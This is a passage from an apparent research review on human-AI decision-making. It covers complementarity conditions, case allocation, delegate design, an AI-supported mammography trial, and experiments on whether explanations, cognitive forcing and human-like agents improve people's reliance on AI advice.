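Synergy requires both results to be positive, but for the hotel reviews the first is −4 percentage points and the second is 14. The equations also show why average accuracy alone can't predict synergy. If a person and an AI system make exactly the same mistakes, neither can correct the other, however good they are. The conditions are more complicated with more than two options, since the pair may settle on an answer that neither first proposed, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out.

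Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven clinical case studies and found what they call a "dominance trap". When the AI was much stronger than the doctors, the doctors could stop correcting it, and the synergy disappeared even though the AI still made mistakes. Margondai and colleagues cite a similar result in which recruiters with high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

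People can also lose by giving AI too little weight. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a trial of difficult diagnoses in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the trial used written cases rather than patients. But a newer model would not necessarily have helped the doctors more, since they gained almost nothing from one that scored 16 points higher than they did while using it.

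### Who should take which case?

Instead of having a person check every answer, a designer can send some cases to the AI and others to the person. Suppose an insurance office receives equal numbers of standard and unusual claims. These accuracy figures are invented:

| | Standard claims | Unusual claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Person alone | 80% | 85% | 82.5% |
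| AI takes standard claims, person takes unusual ones | 95% | 85% | 90% |

People and the AI do equally well overall, but sending each kind of claim to whichever handles it better raises the average by 7.5 percentage points. That gain depends entirely on telling the two kinds of claim apart. If nobody can, the office can only divide the claims at random, and the average stays at 82.5% however many go to each.

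Usually the sorting will be partly right. Let q be the chance of recognising a claim's kind correctly, whichever kind it is. A claim that goes to the right place has a 90% chance of a correct decision on average. With every claim in the wrong place, the person would get 80% of the standard ones right and the AI 70% of the unusual ones, which averages 75%. Overall accuracy is therefore:

90q + 75(1 − q) = 75 + 15q

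At q = 0.8, the office gets 87% of claims right. At q = 0.5, which is guessing, its accuracy falls back to 82.5%. If unusual claims tend to look standard, so that q falls below 0.5, the office would do better without a system for allocating claims.

Better AI can also remove the benefit. If a new model scored 99% on standard claims and 90% on unusual ones, it would average 94.5% alone, while an office that kept sending unusual claims to the person would get 92%. Allocation produces synergy only while the person is better than the AI at some kind of case that somebody can recognise in advance. That may be one reason combinations did so badly in 2024 when the AI was stronger.

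Checking every answer could achieve higher accuracy than allocation. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated within each kind of claim, someone who always knew which of them to believe would get about 97% right. But they would have to judge each disputed answer correctly, while allocation requires only a judgement about the kind of case, which people can learn. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which reviews earlier experiments, finds synergy more likely when people are trained in what they and the AI each do well.

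### An agent designed for the cases it will get

The insurance office used the AI without changing its design. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) ask how to design an AI agent when its developer knows that people will use it for only some cases. Their agent is a delegate in a strict sense, because it acts without anyone reviewing its choice.

In their model, the person and the agent each have only some of the facts. A shopper knows how much she wants an item, for instance, and the agent has information about market conditions. The shopper can't distinguish between cases that differ only in market conditions, so she has to treat them alike, and the agent has the same limitation with her preferences. She delegates a type of purchase if the agent usually does better on it than she does. The agent then follows a rule its designer chose in advance.

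One of their examples is a grid of numbers, to which the shopping labels here are an addition. Each number is the most that the shopper should pay, in dollars:

| Purchase (only the shopper knows) | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

All 16 cases are equally likely and the penalty for a wrong price is the square of the error, so the shopper's best price for each purchase is the average of its row. That average is $40 for C, which is always right, and $12 for A, B and D, which is usually far off.

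A designer who wants the agent to do well on everything will use the average of each column, which gives prices of $14, $12, $40 and $10. The shopper then hands A, B and D to the agent and keeps C, and the average penalty for the shopper and agent together is 54.5. But the agent never handles C, so C shouldn't affect the agent's prices. If the designer leaves C out, the prices become $5.33, $2.67, $40 and $0, and the average penalty falls to 5.3.

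If the new agent had to make all the purchases itself, it would do worse than the original, with an average penalty of 268 compared with 202. A company that chose between the two by testing each alone would pick the original, which is the wrong one for this shopper.

The designer's problem is therefore to choose R, the set of cases the agent should handle. The best choice minimises the total expected penalty:

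Σ (over kinds C not in R) P(C) × person's penalty + Σ (over kinds C in R) P(C) × agent's penalty

Here P(C) is how often each kind of case occurs, and the agent's rule is the best one for the cases in R. Greenwood and colleagues prove that solving this gives the best possible agent, and that people will then use it for exactly the cases in R. They also prove several less convenient results:

- An agent designed to do well on everything can be worse for the pair than the best delegate by any amount.
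- Finding the best delegate is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. Four kinds of case give only 16 possible sets, but 30 give more than a billion. Efficient methods do exist for some simpler problems, for example when the person or the agent has only a few facts that the other lacks.
- An agent designed for maximum use can also be worse than the best delegate by any amount. A company that earns money from each purchase may therefore want a different agent from the one its customers need.

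A developer might release a general agent, see what people use it for, improve it for those cases and repeat. This process always settles on a design, but not necessarily the best one. The paper's example is a flight-booking agent that nobody uses for business trips, so its designer stops training it on them. That would be sensible for most of its users, but it wouldn't help someone flying to a conference. In simulations where the right action was a weighted sum of the facts, the process came close to the best design when there were many facts.

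The model assumes that people know which kinds of cases the agent handles better than they do. If they do, a pair can never perform worse than its better member alone, yet pairs in experiments often do. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that people may learn an agent's strengths from experience. But someone who books one conference trip a year will learn slowly, and an update to the agent could make what they learned out of date.

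People may also trust AI in the wrong cases, and an agent they trust more may help them less. They tend to trust AI that agrees with them, especially when they feel confident, but it can correct them only by disagreeing. According to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), no single model can be best at both earning this trust and improving the pair's performance.

### One radiologist and an AI system, or two radiologists

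The strongest evidence that dividing the work can succeed outside the laboratory comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which software decided how many radiologists should look. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the new procedure:

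1. The software gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads those that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. The radiologists see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the image unaided and then look at marks that the software has placed on suspicious areas.
4. A radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

The software is good at the sorting that the insurance office found difficult. In an interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% of mammograms that scored 10 contained 85% of the cancers that the radiologists found. Lång and colleagues also tried to use the radiologists' tendency to be influenced by AI, expecting a low score to make them less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them more alert.

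Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, according to the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group.

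These percentages include cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed later, in most cases before the next round. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers (338 against 262), so most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer turning up afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the study ended, and others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Most were invasive, which suggests that many mattered, but Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

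The trial did not test the software alone, so it can't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than AI by itself. It does show that radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, with little more than half the reading. That comparison is probably more useful to a health service that has too few radiologists and is legally required to have one make the decision.

The result might not carry over to a different setting. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support they found 75% of the cancers, down from 81% without it, but correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%. The AI's settings were meant to match radiologists' performance in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and its advice seems to have made the radiologists more reluctant to flag a possible cancer. A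 hospital could prefer either result, depending on how it weighs missed cancers against false alarms.

### Questions that accuracy can't settle

If an AI system diagnoses more accurately alone than a doctor does with its help, leaving the doctor out would improve accuracy. But patients may need somebody to answer for a mistake. Sánchez contrasts a licensed doctor, whom a patient or a court can identify, with an AI system whose developer, hospital and users share the responsibility. This is a reason to keep a person in charge, though it doesn't make the person's decisions any better. A hospital that requires a doctor's signature so that someone is accountable still needs to find out how many of the system's correct diagnoses the doctor overrules.

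Responsibility can also extend beyond the person who makes the final decision. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist made every decision to call a woman back, but the software determined whether a second radiologist would look at her mammogram. If a single reader missed a cancer that a second might have caught, the hospital would have to answer for both the reading and the choice of threshold for a second one.

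Some tasks, like telling bedtime stories, an example from Lubars and Tan's survey, are worth doing for their own sake, even if an AI could do them better. The experiments also give little evidence about the future, since they mostly measure how people perform while using AI, not what they can still do without it a year later.

Other choices have no correct answer. Margondai and colleagues distinguish between knowing what one wants and being able to check what one gets. An experiment can test whether the traveller notices that an agent has booked the wrong date, but not whether she is right to pay an extra $90 to avoid a night at Madrid airport.

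## Do explanations help people rely on AI when they should?

An agent that picks the wrong date does no harm if the traveller notices before she pays. Developers of explainable AI hope to make such mistakes easier to notice by showing people the reasons for an output, since people may see when the reasons are bad. AutoAnalysis could not isolate the effect of explanations, but other experiments have given people the same task with and without them. In most of these experiments, explanations made people follow AI more often but did not make them much better at telling good advice from bad.

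### Explanations raise trust a little

Many researchers have asked only whether people trust an AI system more when it explains itself. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results and found an average correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. Squaring that figure shows that about 4% of the variation in trust is associated with variation in explainability. The abstract calls the correlation "moderate", but the paper's own scale classes anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak.

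The results also varied a good deal between studies, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The paper's estimates imply that the true correlation varies across settings with a standard deviation of about 0.095. In a new setting, the correlation could therefore plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.38, so a designer can't count on an explanation to raise trust. The correlation also doesn't show that explanations produced the trust, since people who like a system may rate everything about it highly.

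An experiment by Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, gives better evidence of cause. The 128 participants saw seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain a model, such as a diagram of what raised or lowered one patient's predicted risk of death. They saw each chart both alone and with a text written by an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used such charts gained the most. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but the results for those 75 were similar.

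One of the texts shows how such a gain can arise without real understanding. It accompanied a heatmap of a circuit board, on which yellow marked the area the model had flagged as suspicious. After explaining the colours, the text added that similar heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. The researchers had instructed the model that wrote the text to include such figures if it had them. The heatmap was among the charts with the largest gains in both understanding and trust, and some of the extra trust may have come from the claim about accuracy.

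Neither the meta-analysis nor this experiment measured whether people made correct decisions. Truss and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood each model, but not to make decisions or find mistakes. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that designers of high-stakes systems also test whether people can detect errors.

Trust ratings are at best a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

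### Two measures of reliance

To separate good reliance from bad, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that compare a person's answers before and after seeing the AI's advice:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often a person who starts wrong switches to correct advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often a person who starts right resists wrong advice.

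*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses both measures, which leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Perfect reliance would mean 100% on both.

In an invented example, a loan officer makes yes-or-no decisions on 100 past applications and initially disagrees with the AI system on 60 of them. The system is right in 40 of those disagreements, and she is right in 20.

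| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Resists wrong advice | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Disputed cases right in the end | 40 of 60 | 40 of 60 |

The explanation led the user to side with the system in 52 disputes instead of 44. She got four more cases right by accepting good advice and four more wrong by accepting bad advice, so her accuracy didn't change. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

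The system's accuracy determines whether such a change looks like progress. Suppose the explanation changes her two percentages in the same way, but the system is right in 50 of the 60 disputes. She then makes five more correct switches and resists two fewer wrong recommendations, for a net gain of three cases. If the system is right in only 30, she gains three cases and loses six. An experiment in which explanations improve people's accuracy may therefore show only that the AI was usually right and they followed it more.

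Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing cases on which the AI was right exactly half the time. They asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted in the text. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

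They conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often. That is possible, but their data also fit a drop in self-reliance of up to 10 percentage points, which would cancel the benefit. Participants with explanations still got only 56% of the reviews right. They also gave the AI almost the same trust rating as the others (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), so researchers using only a questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour.

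*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to accept correct advice than explanations based on features alone did. But they also made people less likely to resist wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain. The estimated drop in resistance to wrong advice, for instance, ranges from 1% to about 25%.

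### Why explanations can look better than they are

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in the earlier evidence for explanations. They looked at eight experiments in which explanations had improved people's results, and in every one the AI alone did better than people working with it. On a task about the nutritional content of food, for example, people alone scored 46%, people with the AI 74% and the AI alone 75%. When the AI is so much better than the person, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their scores, even a meaningless explanation that sounds convincing.

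Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their main study, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions. Some came from the AI and others from human experts.

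People working with the AI outperformed both people working alone and the AI alone, but those who saw explanations did not do significantly better than those who saw only how confident the AI was. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, as they do for the loan officer.

Language models can now write fluent explanations for almost anything, but the basic pattern still seems to hold. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from the AI model GPT-5.1. The model had separately assessed the photographs, the technical details and everything together. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw the separate verdicts, an explanation, or both. The researchers chose the cars so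 that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| All three verdicts, with explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The fuller display raised accuracy by about five percentage points, mainly because the advice was usually right. If the model had been right only half the time and participants had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have risen from 55.8% to just 56.4%. Explanations alone had a smaller effect of the same kind. They made people more likely to follow correct advice, but the researchers found no sign that explanations helped anyone spot wrong advice. Every group would have done better by always following the model.

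Participants also followed the advice more when the verdicts on the photographs and the technical details agreed. The researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Relying on it was still a reasonable habit, because agreement between two sources is often a good sign in ordinary use. But participants didn't become more cautious when the verdicts conflicted, even though the main reason to show the verdicts separately would have been to warn participants.

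### The cost of checking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely study each explanation because doing so takes effort. Instead, people form a general impression of how good the system is, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. A better explanation won't help much if nobody reads it closely, so the researchers tested "cognitive forcing", a technique from medicine that interrupts a quick judgement to make people think.

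They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. One group had no AI. Two groups saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw its confidence when it was unsure. The other three groups used cognitive forcing designs:

- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
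- **Update:** people decided alone first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, though people still accepted some bad suggestions that they would have avoided without the AI. However, the designs that reduced over-reliance most were also the ones people trusted and liked less and found harder to use. A company that chose the design its customers trusted most would probably pick one that led to worse decisions. The forcing designs also gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who don't, so they may be least helpful to the users who most need them.

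In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that over-reliance is often a choice rather than a failure of thinking, because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

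For example, suppose an assistant's answers are wrong 1 time in 20, an undetected mistake takes 15 minutes to fix, and checking always finds it. Checking then saves an average of 45 seconds of repair time per answer, so it isn't worth doing if it takes two minutes, but it is if an explanation cuts that to 20 seconds. If the assistant improves and is wrong only 1 time in 100, checking saves an average of 9 seconds, less than the 20 it takes, and a sensible user stops doing it. If a mistake could kill a patient, checking would be worth much more time.

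This account also helps explain why most explanations fail. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of earlier experiments, finds that feature-importance explanations rarely lead to appropriate reliance, and argues that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. The list of points for the loan applicant, for example, can help the officer find a mistake in the data, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed, but not a mistake in the model's reasoning.

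### Explanations that adapt to the user's trust

Most systems give sceptics and enthusiasts the same explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested adapting the explanation to the person. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, with 30 problems each. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. After each problem, they rated how much they trusted the AI to help them.

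Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they followed its advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Raising trust would therefore help doctors who reject too much good advice but harm those who already accept too much bad advice.

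The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its recommendation when trust was low, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but did not reduce under-reliance. The approach also worked with a real language model in place of the simulated AI. Each group had only 20 doctors, so the best results may overstate what most users would gain.

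Using this outside an experiment would be difficult because the system has to know how much the user trusts it. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which few working doctors would put up with. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from behaviour instead, but none of their methods was accurate enough. Doctors also seldom learn the correct diagnosis within seconds, so their trust might change more slowly than the participants' did.

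The user's trust is also an imperfect signal for when to show a counter-explanation. A doctor who trusts a reliable system would keep being shown arguments against correct diagnoses. Bansal and colleagues had tried a different signal, the AI's own confidence, and explained the alternative answer only when the AI was unsure. This did not significantly improve accuracy, although there were hints that people became better at judging when to agree with the AI. Combining the two signals might work better, since a counter-explanation is most useful when the user trusts the AI but the AI's confidence is low.

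### Explaining what would change the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For the applicant who scored 62%, it might be "with $3,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan". Such explanations seem natural, since people often ask why one thing happened rather than another. Most methods produce a single alternative, but an interval counterfactual gives ranges, such as any debt between $2,000 and $5,000 combined with an income between $48,000 and $55,000.

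Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two kinds with feature-importance scores and with no explanation. Their 236 participants estimated house prices after seeing each house's details and an AI model's prediction. Those who received interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than those who received no explanation. They also chose the model's estimate over their own more often when they later had to pick one.

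The study found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so it does not support the abstract's claim that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations". On the paper's scale, intervals reduced errors by 0.164, single counterfactuals by 0.123 and feature-importance scores by 0.097. Only the reduction for intervals was statistically significant, but that does not by itself show that intervals are better than the other types.

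The evidence that explanations improve understanding is weaker still. In another part of the experiment, participants saw only the details of a house and guessed what the model would predict. None of the explanations made them better at this, so they seem to have learned little about how the model worked. Using the model's estimates more often probably helped on average, since people made larger errors when they relied on themselves. But people would also improve on average by accepting every estimate from a model more accurate than they are, even if they couldn't tell which estimates were wrong.

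### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In all these designs, the AI still produces an answer, and many people don't look beyond it. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative he called evaluative AI. The person decides which options to consider, and the software presents evidence for and against each one without recommending any.

One way to build this is to calculate the weight of each piece of evidence, which depends on how much more common a fact is under one option than under another. Suppose 30% of borrowers who defaulted had missed a card payment the year before, compared with 10% of those who repaid. A missed payment is then three times as common among defaulters, so it triples the odds of default. If six years in the same job is half as common among defaulters, it halves the odds. Taking logarithms of these ratios turns multiplication into addition, so the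 software can show each fact as a longer or shorter bar for or against the loan. This works only if the facts are roughly independent, because otherwise the software counts overlapping evidence twice.

If about 20% of applicants default, the odds of default before any evidence are 1 to 4. The missed payment raises them to 3 to 4, and the steady job lowers them to 3 to 8, which is a 27% chance of default. If the loan officer knows that the missed payment was the card company's mistake, she can leave it out, and the odds fall to 1 to 8, or a chance of about 11%. She can do this while making her own decision, whereas an officer who has already seen a recommendation to refuse the loan has to decide to overrule it.

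In 2024 Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a design of this kind. People who received evidence for and against each option decided more accurately than people who received either a recommendation or only an explanation of the AI's prediction. They also relied less on the AI, though this led to slightly more under-reliance than a recommendation did. The result is encouraging, but there is far more evidence on ordinary explanations.

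Two other studies give indirect support. In a pilot by Bansal and colleagues, explaining both possible answers increased over-reliance less than explaining only the AI's choice, but led to slightly worse results overall. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying more. This doesn't show that the evidence made people more careful, because those who already distrust a system may be more likely to look at the evidence.

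Evaluative AI takes more effort to use than a recommendation, so it probably shares the drawbacks of cognitive forcing. A hurried officer can compare the lengths of the bars and infer the recommendation that the designer left out. The approach also discards useful information when the AI is much better than the person. It suits decisions where the person has information the system lacks, as the loan officer does.

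### Should researchers move beyond explainable AI?

Results like these have led some researchers to call for an end to much of this work. In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and 47 colleagues (2026) criticise explanations that developers add to a complex model afterwards to build users' trust. They don't object to models simple enough to read directly, or to tools that help engineers find faults.

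One of their main arguments concerns explanations of a complex model that come from a separate, simpler one, as they often do. If the simpler model matched the complex one completely, people could read the simpler model instead and would need no explanation of the complex one. If it doesn't match completely, the explanation is either wrong about what the complex model does or right to an unknown degree. Users may then come to trust a system because of reasons that played no part in its output.

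Afroogh and colleagues would put more effort into verification, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They would also pursue interpretability research into how models work internally, without presenting the results as explanations for ordinary users.

The dilemma is convincing for an explanation whose purpose is to describe the model. If a regulator wants to know whether a bank's model penalises applicants for where they live, an explanation that is only roughly faithful could hide the answer. The dilemma is less convincing for an explanation that points to something people can check for themselves, such as the circuit-board heatmap. An inspector who looks at the yellow area can see whether a component is missing, even if the colours represent the model's calculations badly. In the study that Truss and colleagues took the heatmap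 from, such heatmaps also raised the share of defects that inspectors found from 82% to 93%, without slowing them down.

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a virtual egg cooker's settings, such as the egg's starting temperature, until the egg came out soft-boiled. An AI system recommended values, and participants had up to five attempts at each of six eggs. Here too, explanations helped people succeed more often and in fewer attempts, without making the task feel harder. It made no difference whether the explanation was a bar chart, a set of rules or a few sentences.

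The explanations in that experiment told people which settings were worth changing and within what range, so they were partly extra advice. Participants could also test the advice straight away by cooking another egg, whereas a loan officer waits years to learn whether she was right and never finds out about the applicants she turns down. The result is good evidence for giving people information they can use and test, but weaker evidence that learning an AI's reasons helps them judge a single recommendation.

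The two positions are closer than the call to move on suggests. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, for instance, co-wrote both the position paper and the study of house prices. Unlike an explanation, expert testing can establish how often a system is wrong and whether anyone should use it. But an inspector who knows that the system misses 1 defect in 50 still has to decide whether to pass a particular board.

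## Does a character or a conversation change how far people trust an explanation?

Those experiments mostly presented explanations as highlighted words, charts or short texts. In many products, an assistant with a name, and perhaps a voice or a face, now tells users why a system produced its answer, and users can often ask it questions. Shneiderman has argued against human-like designs since the 1990s. In experiments, such designs have often raised people's trust without detectably improving their decisions.

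### A character called Gloria

In *Do you trust me?*, an early test from the University of Augsburg in Germany, Weitz, Schiller and colleagues (2019) had 30 people speak ten words into a speech recogniser, which guessed each word and showed a picture explaining its guess. For half of them, a virtual agent, an animated woman called Gloria, also commented on the results. The people with Gloria trusted the recogniser significantly more, as measured by a seven-point questionnaire.

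Gloria seems to have reduced people's suspicion of the recogniser more than she improved their opinion of how well it worked. The clearest differences were that people with Gloria were less wary of the system (1.53 against 3.80) and found it less deceptive (1.67 against 3.53). They also rated it as more reliable and dependable, but those differences were not statistically significant.

To find out which features of Gloria mattered, Weitz, Schiller and colleagues (2020), in *Let me explain!*, compared four groups of 15 people:

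| Group | What participants received | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | The recogniser's guess, its confidence and the explanatory picture | 4.48 |
| Text | The same, plus Gloria's comments in a separate window | 4.89 |
| Voice | The same comments, spoken by a synthetic voice | 5.12 |
| Embodied agent | The same comments, spoken by an animated figure that moved its lips and gestured | 5.42 |

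The comments came from a set of prepared phrases. Gloria acknowledged each recording, reported the recogniser's confidence, and named the phoneme (a unit of sound) that most supported its guess. Two of the ten words, "core" and "eleven", were missing from the recogniser's training data, so it was bound to get them wrong. The researchers wanted people to see explanations of mistakes as well as successes.

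Weitz and colleagues had predicted that trust would rise in the order of the table. They tested for a steady rise and found one (p = 0.001), which accounted for about 16% of the variation in trust.

The two papers should not count as independent evidence, because the larger study apparently reused the 30 participants from 2019 and added 30 more. The ages and genders of the two 2019 groups exactly match those of two groups in the larger study, and the average trust without an agent is also the same. The 2019 paper lists the average with Gloria as 5.12, but its test statistics fit 5.42, the figure in the later paper. If the text and voice groups were added later, some of the differences between groups may reflect who happened to take part at the time.

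### How LIME draws a heat map

The pictures that Gloria commented on came from LIME, a method that can explain the output of almost any classifier. The Augsburg recogniser worked on spectrograms, which are images of sound. Time runs from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and the shade of each point shows how loud that frequency was at that moment. If someone says "seven", LIME produces its map as follows:

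1. An algorithm divides the spectrogram into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. LIME makes many copies of the image and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. The recogniser processes every copy, which shows how strongly it still favours "seven" when parts of the sound are hidden.
4. LIME fits a much simpler model that predicts the recogniser's score from the patches that are visible.
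5. Patches that raise the score for "seven" appear in green, and patches that lower it appear in red.

The simpler model can be a plain sum. In an invented example with three patches, let x be 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Suppose the recogniser gives "seven" a score of 0.90 with everything visible, 0.50 without the first patch, 0.70 without the second and 0.95 without the third. The weights are then w₁ = 0.40, w₂ = 0.20 and w₃ = −0.05, so the first two patches are green and the third is red. LIME estimates such weights from many random combinations of hidden patches rather than by hiding one patch at a time.

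The sum can also describe the recogniser poorly. If the recogniser needs only one of two patches, hiding either one alone changes nothing, but hiding both ruins the score. A sum with a single weight for each patch cannot express that. Afroogh and colleagues' objection to explaining a complex model with a simpler one therefore applies to LIME.

To help participants understand the maps, the researchers gave them instructions for reading spectrograms and marked where each phoneme began and ended. Even so, when asked whether the maps were sufficient, people gave ratings of around 4 out of 7, with no significant difference between the four groups (p = 0.495). Gloria raised trust in the recogniser without detectably improving people's opinion of the explanations she presented. With only 15 people in each group, however, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

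### Extra information or human likeness?

The difference in trust between having no agent and having the full animated Gloria was 0.94 points. Nearly half of that difference, 0.41 points, was already present when people received her comments as text, with no voice or face.

The two papers disagree about whether those comments told people anything new. The 2019 paper describes them as redundant, while the 2020 paper calls them additional information. Both make some sense. A remark that the second phoneme mattered most repeats what a green patch shows, but someone who can't read a spectrogram may learn it only from the remark.

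The remaining 0.53 points are the difference between the text group and the embodied group, who received the same comments. This is the best estimate of the effect of human likeness, but it is uncertain because the difference, calculated from the published averages, falls short of the usual standard for significance (p is about 0.09 in a two-sided test). Voice and gestures can also help people notice information. Text in a separate window is easier to overlook than a voice, and some participants mentioned that Gloria's pointing drew their attention to the right part of the spectrogram, though an arrow might have done the same.

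The study doesn't show whether the higher trust was deserved. All four groups used the same recogniser, which was certain to get at least two of the ten words wrong, so either 5.42 was too much trust or the 4.48 from people without an agent was too little. The researchers could not tell which, because participants made no decisions that could turn out right or wrong.

In an earlier study, published in 1999, Susanne van Mulken, Elisabeth André and Jochen Müller tested personified interfaces and found no significant gain in trustworthiness. The Augsburg studies, which André also worked on, attribute the difference in results to the poor quality of virtual agents in the 1990s. That may be right, but nobody has tested it by comparing an old character with a new one in the same experiment.

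### The same words in another voice

Later experiments have isolated human likeness better by keeping the words identical. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, each with three possible diagnoses. Participants chose one, heard a recommendation from what they took to be an AI symptom checker, and chose again. For half the cases they heard an expressive female voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and for the other half a flat, lower-pitched machine voice.

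Participants rated the expressive voice as warmer, more natural and more trustworthy, but no more competent. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the recommendation contradicted it and in 1.2% when the recommendation agreed, with no significant difference between the voices.

Agreement raised people's confidence by about one point more than contradiction did, on a seven-point scale, and this effect probably differed between the two voices by no more than a third of a point. The estimate for changes of diagnosis is much less precise, because people changed their diagnosis after agreement only 4 times in 324. Participants found both voices fairly artificial, so a more lifelike voice might have more influence.

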